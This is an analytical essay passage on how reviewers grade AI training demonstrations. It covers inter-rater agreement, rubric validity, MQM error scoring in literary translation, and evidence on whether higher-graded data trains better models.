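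Experts who regraded 210 of the answers averaged an F1 of 95.7 out of 100 against the established labels. Like the figures above, this score needs careful reading because most of the answers were wrong, and a reviewer who called every answer wrong would have scored about 83. The experts did better on Llama's answers (about 99) than on GPT-4's (92), perhaps because the stronger model's mistakes were subtler.

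Kamoi and colleagues got this result after deliberately avoiding tasks such as summarization, where people differ over which content is important. They still had to remove 3.8% of cases, because the verdict was subjective or the error was of another kind, such as bad grammar. Three of their four tests correspond closely to false claims, unmet instructions and faulty reasoning in the list of error types for demonstrations, so reviewers might agree well on those. But the experts only had to say whether an answer contained an error, which is easier to agree on than which words to mark.

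Agreement is lower when people choose the answer they prefer. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI's labellers agreed about 73% of the time. Experts did no better on longer texts in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), where three of them compared each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, where random choices would give 50%, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was 0.50 for law and regulation but only 0.35 for the arts.

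Ratings of separate qualities fall between these cases. Nvidia's *HelpSteer* (2023) asked people to rate answers from a language model on five scales. Its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), reports kappa, with partial credit for near misses, before and after the team clarified its guidelines:

| Quality | At first | After clearer guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 |
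| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 |

Reviewers agreed on helpfulness almost as much as on correctness, so a broad question isn't necessarily unreliable. However, the guidelines defined correctness to include covering everything the instruction required, so it was partly a judgement of completeness. The low agreement on coherence may be another effect of skew, if nearly all the answers were coherent.

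The clarifications covered ordinary questions, such as how to rate helpfulness when the prompt is unclear, or whether coherence depends on earlier turns of a conversation. A calibration meeting would settle questions like these.

Clearer wording doesn't remove all disagreement, though. *LoCar* (2026), a study of voice assistants for cars, found high agreement on honorifics and on responses to harmful questions. Agreement was lower on conciseness and on whether the assistant had asked for clarification in the right way, because several responses could be partly acceptable. In *Exposía*, agreement was lowest on content criteria, such as a proposal's motivation and methodology, even though one group of instructors had held weekly calibration meetings throughout the semester.

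### Criteria that experts write for each prompt

Since 2025, many projects have graded answers against a list of specific criteria instead of asking generally whether they are helpful. HealthBench, which OpenAI published that year, has 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations. A grader decides whether an answer meets each criterion for its conversation. Such lists should make grading more consistent, though they may not capture everything that makes an answer good.

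*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 34 criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations. When physicians judged the same answer on the same criterion, they disagreed 22.5% of the time. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so random verdicts at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. The observed agreement of 77.5% therefore corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.36.

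Differences in how strict the physicians were explain very little of this disagreement. The physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 15.8%. The other 81.8% came from the particular combination of physician, criterion and answer, or from chance. Leaving out the votes of the seven most unusual graders reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The statistical corrections for strictness that help with novice translation reviewers would therefore help little here.

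The physicians did disagree more when the conversation lacked information:

| Kind of conversation | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Medical knowledge itself is uncertain | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Surprisingly, real medical uncertainty made no difference. Perhaps physicians can still agree that an answer should admit when the evidence is unclear. But when the patient's age or symptoms are missing, each physician may imagine a different patient. Multi-SFT had a similar problem with prompts such as one that asked how many awards "the actress" had won without naming her. Some reviewers treated such prompts as invalid, while others filled in the missing information themselves. Repairing prompts before grading should therefore help, but perhaps not much, since the distinction between missing details and real uncertainty explained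 only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement.

Criteria that experts write for a single prompt may be easier to apply. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 legal and financial professionals, who wrote 1,100 questions with 10 to 30 criteria each. Each criterion had to cover one thing, contain all the information needed to judge it, and be worded so that most readers would reach the same verdict. For example, one requires an answer about a bank's cash reserves to give at least three numerical warning signs. Two experts who graded answers to 101 of the questions agreed with a kappa of 0.589.

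That is well above the rough figure for HealthBench, and the narrower wording may be the reason. The comparison is imperfect because the subjects and graders differ and kappa depends on how many criteria the answers meet. But it suggests that a list of required content would help reviewers agree on what is missing.

### Is the criterion met, and does it belong?

The kappa of 0.589 measures agreement only on whether answers met the criteria. Two experts may agree that an answer gives three warning signs but disagree about whether it needed that many. Akyürek and colleagues tested the choice of criteria separately by showing each list to an independent expert. These experts endorsed 93.9% of the criteria as accurate, relevant and well constructed.

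This second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The experts were shown a finished list and could accept or reject its items, so an expert who accepted everything would have produced 100%. The figure also gives little information about what the lists left out. A stricter test would be to have two experts independently write lists for the same question and count the criteria the lists share.

*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports a test like this with language models as the graders. When each model wrote its own criteria, the average correlation between their scores was only about 0.24. Giving the models the same headings, with no content underneath, more than doubled that correlation. People may behave differently, but the result is a warning for any project that gives its reviewers a shared form, because the form can raise agreement even if the reviewers still differ as much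 as before about what makes a good answer.

The choice of criteria can matter more than who applies them. *RubricBench* (2026) tested how often people could pick the better of two answers. They were right 92% of the time with human-written criteria and 61% of the time with criteria from Google's Gemini, compared with 50% for guessing. With the same change in criteria, Gemini's own accuracy as a judge fell from 83% to 54%.

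Experts can also endorse criteria that are wrong. HealthBench Professional is a newer test with 525 cases from clinicians' work and criteria by physicians, as *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it. *Position* (2026), a paper about treatment outcomes in medical AI, compared its 1,135 criteria with published guidelines, using a language model whose results people checked:

| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
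| A guideline supports the criterion | 881 |
| The guideline says nothing about it | 67 |
| The guideline contradicts it | 28 |
| The guideline notes a lack of evidence or consensus | 9 |
| Not a clinical matter, such as formatting | 150 |

Guidelines can be out of date, so the 28 contradictions may not all be mistakes. But where a criterion is wrong, two physicians could agree that an answer meets it, and the project would still train its model on bad advice.

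A third option on the grading form would help separate disagreements about an answer from disagreements about the criteria. In *RAR^2* (2026), a study of criteria as training rewards, experts could label each criterion "pass", "fail" or "drop", where "drop" meant that it should not count for that answer. With only "pass" and "fail", a reviewer who thinks a criterion is irrelevant has to pass an answer that doesn't meet it or fail an answer that seems good. Either choice can look like a disagreement about the answer when the reviewer is really objecting to the criterion. Reviewers of demonstrations could also have a "drop" option, and a criterion that several of them drop should go back to its author.

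### When both reviewers may be right

Some researchers argue that disagreement often reflects legitimate differences, which a project shouldn't try to remove. *Using Model Disagreement to Identify Unstable Regions in MT Evaluation* (Iakivchuk, 2026) cites work on hate speech in which annotators' disagreements followed demographic differences, so a majority vote could overlook the people the speech targeted. A project that asks whether an answer is offensive or patronizing could have the same problem.

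Iakivchuk makes a similar case for the severity of translation errors. The study trained a model to predict whether professional reviewers had found no error, a minor error or a major one in a passage. It then divided new passages into those where the model's prediction matched the reviewer's label and those where it didn't, and trained a fresh model on each group:

| Training passages | Accuracy on matching passages | Accuracy on mismatching passages |
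|---|---|---|
| Matching | 91.3% | 20.8% |
| Mismatching | 15.2% | 53.4% |

Each model did much better on its own kind of passage. Iakivchuk concludes that the reviewers applied at least two coherent but incompatible ideas of severity.

However, the way the study divided the passages could produce this pattern even without such ideas. In the mismatching group, the first model's prediction was always wrong. A new model could simply learn to avoid that prediction and guess between the other two labels. It would then be right about half the time on similar passages and nearly always wrong on the rest, which is close to what happened. The experiment also compares reviewers with a model, but the claim is about how reviewers differ from each other.

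*L2-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models can help language teachers, attributes weak agreement among teachers to different approaches to teaching. Its evidence is that some teachers consistently gave higher scores than others. Those higher scores could equally reflect leniency, which most projects would want to correct.

There is better evidence that much disagreement is avoidable. In *HelpSteer2*, agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 to 0.71 when the team explained what it wanted, and physicians in *HealthBench* disagreed twice as often when information was missing. Neither result suggests a deep conflict of values. But guidelines can also raise agreement by overruling a reasonable preference, which would produce the same figures.

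Some disagreement also comes from individual reviewers being inconsistent, rather than from settled differences in preference. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't measure this, because no physician graded the same case twice. They cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with abnormal cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Translation reviewers who used ordinary ESA were also inconsistent with their own earlier scores.

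A demonstration project could sort disagreements in this order:

1. Show each reviewer the other's reason. If one of them withdraws, somebody had overlooked something. The experts in *Donkii* often changed their minds in this way.
2. If both stand firm, check the specification. If it settles the question, one verdict is wrong for this project, whatever its merits elsewhere.
3. If the specification is silent, ask each reviewer to describe a user who would be better served by their preferred answer. If both can, treat the difference as a preference and don't deduct points for it.

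Suppose a better answer to the credit card question tells the user to pay off £1,500 from savings and keep £500 for emergencies. One reviewer would rather clear the whole debt, because keeping the £500 costs about £100 a year in interest. The other thinks that someone with no savings would have to borrow again if their boiler broke. Both positions are reasonable, so the answer should pass. The original claim that minimum payments don't increase the interest is still an error, because it is false whatever a reviewer prefers.

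If the first reviewer marks a major error and the second marks nothing, averaging their scores gives the answer 2.5 penalty points, which matches neither opinion. It is more useful to record the disagreement and decide whether the specification should resolve it. Otherwise the decision depends on who grades the answer. If the first reviewer grades every answer about debt and rejects those that recommend keeping some savings, the model will learn that reviewer's preference as if it were fact.

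## What does counting errors miss in a helpful answer?

When reviewers settle that a difference between them is a matter of preference, the answer loses no points. An answer can keep a perfect score in this way and still be of little use. Suppose a user has to give a first talk at work in two weeks, is afraid of forgetting what to say halfway through, and asks how to prepare. One writer gives a vague answer:

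> Practise your talk several times before the day. Speak slowly and clearly, and make eye contact with the audience. Good preparation will help you to feel more confident.

Another writer gives a practical one:

> Don't memorise the whole talk, because one forgotten word can then stop you. Learn only your first two sentences by heart. For the rest, write six key words on a card and practise aloud from that. Then practise getting lost. Stop at a random point, look at the card and carry on. After you have done this a few times, losing you're place on the day will feel familiar, and the audience will probably take the silence for a pause.

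The vague answer contains no errors, so it scores 100. The practical answer has one minor error, "you're" for "your". One penalty point in 80 words is 12.5 per 1,000, so a project that accepts 10 points per 1,000 words and sets its pass mark at 90 would give the practical answer 87.5 and fail it. Yet the practical answer addresses what the user is afraid of, while the vague answer would suit anyone giving any talk. Under the logarithmic curve, which is more lenient on short texts, the practical answer would pass with 93.5. It still couldn't outscore the vague answer under any curve, because the vague answer loses no points.

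### Why a perfect score can mean so little

The argument behind this example has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An error score measures departures from the specification.
2. Helpfulness also depends on merits, such as noticing what worries the user, choosing the few points that matter and pitching them at the right level.
3. An answer can lack these merits without departing from the specification.
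4. An answer can therefore have a perfect score and be unhelpful.

A defender of error scores would probably dispute premise 3, since a project could make dullness an error by writing "the answer must be insightful" into its specification. But the dullness of the vague answer isn't in any particular words. To decide whether it was minor or major, a reviewer would have to form an overall opinion of the answer and then record that opinion as an error mark. A specific requirement, such as "the answer must say what to do if you lose your place", works better, but someone has to write it for that prompt.

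Translators of technical texts have less of this problem because the author has already decided what to say. If a washing-machine manual contains the right instructions, so does an error-free translation. A novel is harder to translate because its jokes, rhythm and tone of voice often don't survive sentence-by-sentence translation, and the translator has to create new ones. Literary translation is therefore a good test of whether error scores can detect good writing.

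### Novels and error counts

For *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?*, Zhang, Zhao and Eger (2024) collected 188 paragraphs of classic and contemporary literature in four language pairs. Each paragraph had at least one published human translation, and nine machine systems also translated it. Four students of linguistics or translation evaluated the translations in several ways, and four professional translators gave overall scores to a smaller sample. The table shows how often each method ranked the human translation above those from the strongest systems, such as GPT-4o and DeepL.

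| Evaluators and method | Human translation preferred |
|---|---|
| Students, MQM | 42.7% |
| Students, overall score from 0 to 6 | 42.5% |
| Students, choosing the best and the worst | 82.1% |
| Professional translators, overall score | 94.4% |

The same students preferred the human translation about twice as often when they chose between translations as when they marked errors, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. Ties account for some of the gap, because two translations with no marked errors get the same MQM score, which counts here as a failure to prefer the human one, while a student asked to name the best translation has to pick one. But if counting errors misses some differences in quality, unequal translations should sometimes tie. Of GPT-4o's translations, 16.6% had no marked errors, yet Zhang and colleagues judged them weaker than the human versions in wording or style.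 The professionals also objected that translators deliberately do some of the things MQM penalizes, such as leaving something out or shifting the meaning slightly to make a sentence work.

The results are less damaging to MQM than the percentages make them look. The study assumes that the human translation is better, so it counts a student who sincerely preferred GPT-4o's paragraph as mistaken. The professionals highlighted good and bad passages freely instead of using MQM, so nobody knows what MQM scores they would have given. The students' MQM scores favoured the human translation 91% of the time against the weaker systems. MQM scores averaged over all the paragraphs even put the human translators first, 0.4 points ahead of GPT-4o. MQM identified the best translators over a large sample but often failed to identify the better of two good paragraphs, which is a serious weakness for a project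 that grades demonstrations one at a time.

Machine translation of fiction has improved since then. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 keen readers to compare published English translations of 15 recent novels with translations by a system that combined Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The readers first read about 8,000 words of each version without interruption. After a day's break, they reread the text in passages of about 300 words, highlighted good and poor phrases, and chose the version they preferred.

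Readers chose the human translation in 522 of 772 passages (68%) and in 19 of 30 whole excerpts (63%). Only the result for passages is statistically significant, but the shares are similar, and 30 comparisons are too few to detect a preference of that size reliably. Preferences depended heavily on the book, with readers preferring the machine's version of one novel in 88% of passages and its version of another in only 4%.

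The highlights show where the human translators gained their advantage:

| Highlighted words per 1,000 | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Good phrasing | 108 | 69 |
| Poor phrasing | 43 | 101 |

A count of faults alone would also have favoured the human translators, so error marks don't always miss literary quality, but they may understate it. In a passage from a Polish novel, the machine produced "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing", while the human translator wrote "your eyes can't make out the world". One reader understood the machine's sentence but found the human's much easier and more natural. An MQM reviewer would probably deduct a single point for the machine's awkward wording, the same as for a misspelling.

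Direct evidence also supports MQM. For *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), professional translation vendors assessed more than a million words of machine-translated literature in seven language directions. Four language models produced the translations, each using several methods of revising a first draft. For all four models, MQM and an overall score out of 100 both ranked the same revision method first and the same one last. However, the same annotators gave both scores, and every translation came from a machine, so the experiment couldn't show whether MQM undervalues a human translator's inventions.

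### Measuring invention

Some translation researchers measure merits directly. Guerberof-Arenas and Toral (2022), in *Creativity in translation*, compared three kinds of Catalan and Dutch translation of a Kurt Vonnegut short story: unaided human translation, machine translation corrected by a translator, and machine translation alone. According to Slator's *Creativity in machine translation research*, they distinguished reproductions, which stay close to the original, from creative shifts, which depart from it. Their definition of creativity requires a translation to be acceptable as well as new, so a wild mistranslation earns no credit.

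On every reviewer's marks, the unaided human translation had the highest creativity score, the corrected machine draft the next highest and the uncorrected machine translation the lowest. A translator can remove a machine's errors and still produce something less inventive than a fresh translation. Similarly, a demonstration writer who tidies up a model's answer may produce something less inventive than an answer written from scratch, and an error score would not show the difference.

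Software may be worse than people at finding merits, though it would be cheaper. Gerrits, van Noord and Guerberof Arenas (2026), in *Creativity Bias*, compared automatic metrics and model judges with professionals' annotations of creative shifts and errors, across three genres and three language pairs. Ferstler and colleagues cite the work as evidence that trained metrics give only a weak signal of what people see as literary quality. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of meme translation, warns that model judges may penalize creative solutions. It also points out that the trained metrics weren't designed to isolate a few decisive passages in a long, fluent text. Helpful answers often depend on such passages too. For example, most of the value of the practical answer about the talk lies in the suggestion to practise getting lost.

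### What penalties encourage writers to do

Nobody appears to have measured how demonstration writers respond to error scores, but the incentives are easy to work out. Suppose a writer knows a useful figure and thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that the reviewer will call it a major error. Including it loses 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points on average and gains none, so a writer who cares only about the score should leave it out. The same is true if the risk is one in a hundred. Writers whose pay depends on such a score would learn to write answers that nobody can fault, like the vague one about the talk.

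Longer answers also have more room for mistakes. Dividing the penalty by the word count corrects for this on average, but it doesn't help when a single serious flaw gets an answer rejected. If every 100 words have a 2% chance of containing such a flaw, the project will reject 2% of 100-word answers and 11% of 600-word ones. Writers therefore have a reason to stop at 100 words even when explaining a subject properly would take 600.

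Dividing by the word count also gives writers a reason to pad their answers. The writer of the practical answer could make it pass by pasting the vague answer onto the end. The 28 extra words contain no errors, so the penalty falls from 12.5 to 9.3 points per 1,000 words and the score rises to 90.7. A model trained on many such answers would learn to add platitudes to good advice.

Translators can avoid risk by staying close to the original. In the literary study by Zhang and colleagues, the human translations were the least similar to the originals in sentence structure, scoring 0.21 compared with 0.27 for DeepL. An automatic judge that used GPT-4o mini to find MQM errors rated the human translation above those from the strongest systems in fewer than 10% of cases. A translator whose pay depended on those ratings would have good reason to translate more literally.

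Adding up penalties also misses how errors affect each other. If a bread recipe doubles the flour by mistake, the dough is ruined, and the recipe loses 5 points for a major error. If it doubles the water too, the dough will probably work, but the recipe loses 10 points. Errors can also make each other worse. A wrong dose is more dangerous in an answer that tells the reader to ignore side effects than in one that says when to call a doctor. A project can write rules for such combinations, but a reviewer who considers the whole answer will notice many that the rules don't cover.

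### Judging the parts or the whole

Teachers who grade essays have the same choice between separate scores and an overall verdict. In 2007, Jonsson and Svingby reviewed 75 studies of scoring guides for student work. They concluded that guides make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic, specific to the topic, and accompanied by examples or training, but that using a guide doesn't by itself make judgements valid. Analytic guides for essays tend to rate qualities such as argument and organization, so they can credit merits, unlike a scheme that only subtracts errors.

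In 2001, Waddington compared four ways of marking students' exam translations. Two were based on errors, one was holistic and one combined the approaches. He checked the marks against other evidence of the students' ability and found all four methods about equally valid. That may be because students differ so much in ability that almost any sensible method will put their translations in roughly the right order.

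The method matters more when every translation is good. In the English-to-Russian study that compared hurried and careful reviewers, Popov and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in each passage and also score its accuracy and fluency out of 100. These are the average results for the three leading translations:

| Translation | Penalty points per passage | Accuracy | Fluency | Average of accuracy and fluency |
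|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 9.38 | 80.8 | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| Dubformer | 8.21 | 83.7 | 84.1 | 83.9 |
| Claude 3.5 | 9.27 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 80.6 |

The human translation and Claude's lost almost the same number of points for errors, but the human translation averaged more than 3 points higher for accuracy and fluency. Dubformer lost the fewest points but only matched the human translation's scores. The same reviewers provided all these figures, so differences between reviewers can't explain the discrepancy.

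Severity partly explains this. On the study's five-point scale, errors of meaning had an average severity of 3.9, while errors of form, such as grammar and style, averaged 2.7. A formula that deducts far more points for severe errors therefore mostly measures accuracy, on which the human translator scored below two of the seven machines. It gives little weight to fluency, on which the human scored above all of them. Averaging the accuracy and fluency scores is also a choice of weights, with half given to fluency. A client who needs instructions for operating equipment safely would be right to prefer the penalty points.

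### Giving credit for good work

The simplest fix is to let reviewers mark good passages as well as bad ones. Examiners for the American Translators Association already do something similar by subtracting up to three error points for exceptional work. If a reviewer gave the practical answer about the talk two points of credit, it would finish one point ahead of the vague answer instead of one behind.

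The novel readers' highlights suggest that such marks can carry a lot of information. For each passage, Ferstler and colleagues subtracted the number of words highlighted as poor from the number highlighted as good. When the two versions had different scores, the reader chose the higher-scoring one in 691 of 755 cases (91.5%). Some of this agreement is unavoidable because the same reader made the highlights and the choice, one right after the other. The study also doesn't report how well the poor words alone would have predicted the choice, so it's unclear how much the good words added.

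Reviewers who can praise anything may reward whatever catches their eye. Creativity researchers limit this by deciding in advance where to look. *Beyond Reproduction*, by Zhang, Eger and colleagues, assesses translations of excerpts from 11 books at "Units of Creative Potential", the places where a routine solution is unlikely to be enough. A project could mark such places in its prompts before any answers arrive. For the talk, the obvious place is the moment when the speaker's memory fails. The project would also need to cap the credit reviewers can give and prevent it from cancelling serious errors, since two clever suggestions don't make up for a wrong dose.

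A list of required content for each prompt, like the physicians' criteria in HealthBench, addresses thin answers more directly. If the list for the talk required a way to recover after losing one's place, the vague answer would lose points for omitting it. But a list can be gamed, as an example from literary translation shows. In *LiTransProQA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues argue that existing metrics put mechanical accuracy above artistic expression, and they propose questions about literary quality for a language model to answer. On these questions, the machine-translated novels scored 0.996, and the human translations, which readers preferred, scored 0.920. The machine system had revised its work against a modified version of the same questions, which helps explain its near-perfect score. This can't be the whole explanation, because two metrics not used in the revision also scored the machine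 translations higher.

Demonstration writers who see the criteria could likewise add one sentence for each item and stop there. It might be better to show the list only to the reviewer. The criteria would then have to cover what a competent writer should think of without being told, which seems fair if missing an item can lower the writer's score.

Another option is for the reviewer to set an overall score after marking the errors, as in ESA. This score can reflect merits as well as errors, but the published evidence doesn't prove that reviewers use it that way. *Error Span Annotation* reported that overall scores ranked translation systems better than scores calculated from the marked errors, but it judged both by how closely they matched an existing MQM ranking. That ranking was based on a count of errors, so the experiment couldn't show whether reviewers' scores reflected anything else.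 ESA's guidance also describes the scale largely in terms of how much meaning the translation preserves. A version for demonstrations would need different descriptions, such as "correct, but would suit almost any user" for a middling score.

Giving an overall score also takes more skill. In the literary study, students' overall scores favoured the human translation 42.5% of the time, compared with 94.4% for professionals. The samples differed, but a gap that large suggests that a project can't rely on its least experienced reviewers for overall scores.

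Side-by-side comparison helped the students much more, raising their figure to 82.1%. But the two readers of each novel chose the same version in only 64% of passages, rising to 80% where both had a strong preference. They agreed on the whole excerpt for only 6 of the 15 books, which is no better than chance.

A project that buys only one answer per prompt could compare it with its current model's answer. If reviewers don't find the human-written demonstration more useful, it may not be worth training on. The reviewers shouldn't know which is which, but their guesses could still affect the result. In 30 comparisons, the novel readers correctly identified the machine's version only 17 times, but 28 times they believed that the version they preferred was the human one. Believing that a version was human may have led them to prefer it, or they may have assumed that the one they liked better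 was human.

### Does higher-graded data train better models?

Even a grade that captures everything people value in an answer is useful for training only if higher-graded demonstrations produce better models. Early evidence was encouraging. In the 2023 LIMA study, Zhou and colleagues trained one small model on 2,000 answers from the question site Stack Exchange that had passed a quality filter, and another on 2,000 unfiltered answers. ChatGPT then rated the models' answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. The model trained on filtered answers averaged 3.83 and the other 3.33.

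Also in 2023, Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT grade all 52,000 Alpaca demonstrations out of 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. Their model, AlpaGasus, did better than one trained on the full dataset, as judged by GPT-4. It also did better than one trained on about 9,000 items chosen at random. This control was needed because a smaller dataset might have helped regardless of what was in it.

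The gain may have come just from removing broken items, since Alpaca contained a lot of junk and plain mistakes, so it doesn't show that the grader could tell a good answer from an excellent one. The filter also changed the mix of subjects by removing 88% of the coding items, compared with 82% of the dataset overall, and AlpaGasus was weaker at coding than at other skills. A project that keeps only its highest-graded demonstrations could lose a whole category of prompts because the grader is stricter about that category.

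Random selection has been harder to beat on large collections. In 2025, Ivison and colleagues tested methods of choosing fine-tuning data from pools of up to 5.8 million examples, and many did worse than random selection. The most reliable method chose examples that resembled the tasks the model would face. Several other methods relied on statistics such as how predictable an answer was to a model, so the study isn't a direct test of quality grades. But it suggests that how well examples fit the task can matter more than how they rank in general.

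Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, tried an alternative to selection, which is to keep all the data and label it with its grade:

1. A language model scores each document from 1 to 5 for writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and density of facts, and efficiency. It then gives an overall score.
2. The overall score becomes a label, from "low" to "high", at the start of the document.
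3. A new model trains on the labelled documents and learns what tends to follow each label.
4. At test time, the researchers put a label in front of each question and compare the results.

They applied this to a model with 7.5 billion parameters, which they trained further on a collection of either mathematics or code. The table gives its scores on two tests of each:

| Label at test time | GSM8K (maths) | MATH (maths) | HumanEval (code) | MBPP (code) |
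|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 49.4 | 48.5 | 36.0 | 50.3 |
| Medium-high | 49.1 | 49.0 | 43.2 | 56.6 |
| Medium | 52.1 | 45.1 | 42.0 | 59.6 |
| Medium-low | 48.5 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 60.6 |
| Low | 28.7 | 34.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 |
| Ordinary training, no labels | 43.9 | 38.9 | 35.6 | 49.6 |

The grades carried information, since the best label on each test beat ordinary training by 8 to 11 points. But "high" was not the best label on any test. For code, "medium-low" was best on both tests, and even "low" beat "high".

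The model's code under each label helps explain this. On HumanEval, the model gave a wrong answer about equally often under "high" and "medium-low" (45.5% and 45.2%). Nearly all of the difference between the two labels came from programs that used undefined names, which happened in 12.2% of attempts under "high" and 3.1% under "medium-low". On MBPP, programs under "high" were about 60% longer and more often tried to load software that wasn't available. The model had apparently learned to associate the top grade with the look of professional code. Only about 3.5% of the training code received that grade, and much of it followed narrow templates. Cui and colleagues suspect that the grader confused conventional code with good code.

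These results come from documents that a model graded, not from human-written demonstrations. The labels show what the trained model associates with each grade, but not what would happen if a project discarded everything below the top grade. The researchers did discard data in a separate experiment on mathematics, where they trained models on documents with only the top grade, the top two grades or the top three. Including lower grades gave better results, and the advantage grew with more training. The model trained only on top-grade documents eventually got worse, probably because it repeated a small collection too many times. The researchers didn't train on random collections of the same sizes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the grades from the effect of having more data.

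Labels helped less in supervised fine-tuning. Average scores rose from 36.5 to 37.7 on one dataset, from 49.2 to 50.0 on another and from 43.7 to 45.4 on a third. Cui and colleagues say the gains were smaller because fine-tuning data is already curated, so its items differ less in quality. Some of the gain may come from earlier training, which also used labelled data.

On the third dataset, the team changed the grading method. The language model compared each item with about seven others, choosing the more useful one for training each time, and the researchers calculated a grade from its choices. The average score rose a little further, to 46.1. The comparisons may have helped because single scores tend to bunch together when all the items are fairly good. But the team also changed the criteria, asking specifically about correct answers, sound reasoning and the difficulty of the problem,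 so the improvement could have come from the new criteria.

An overall grade can conceal the grader's preference, as the comments on individual documents show. One document explained to geometry students that "If I live in Los Angeles, then I live in California" is true but its converse is false. It was clear, accurate and free of padding, but it received 3 out of 5, partly because it required no advanced knowledge and everyone knows where Los Angeles is. A document on how to test statistically whether dogs are heavier than cats received 5 on every criterion. For a student who has just started geometry, the Los Angeles example is about as good as an explanation can be, but a project that kept only the documents graded 5 would have discarded it.
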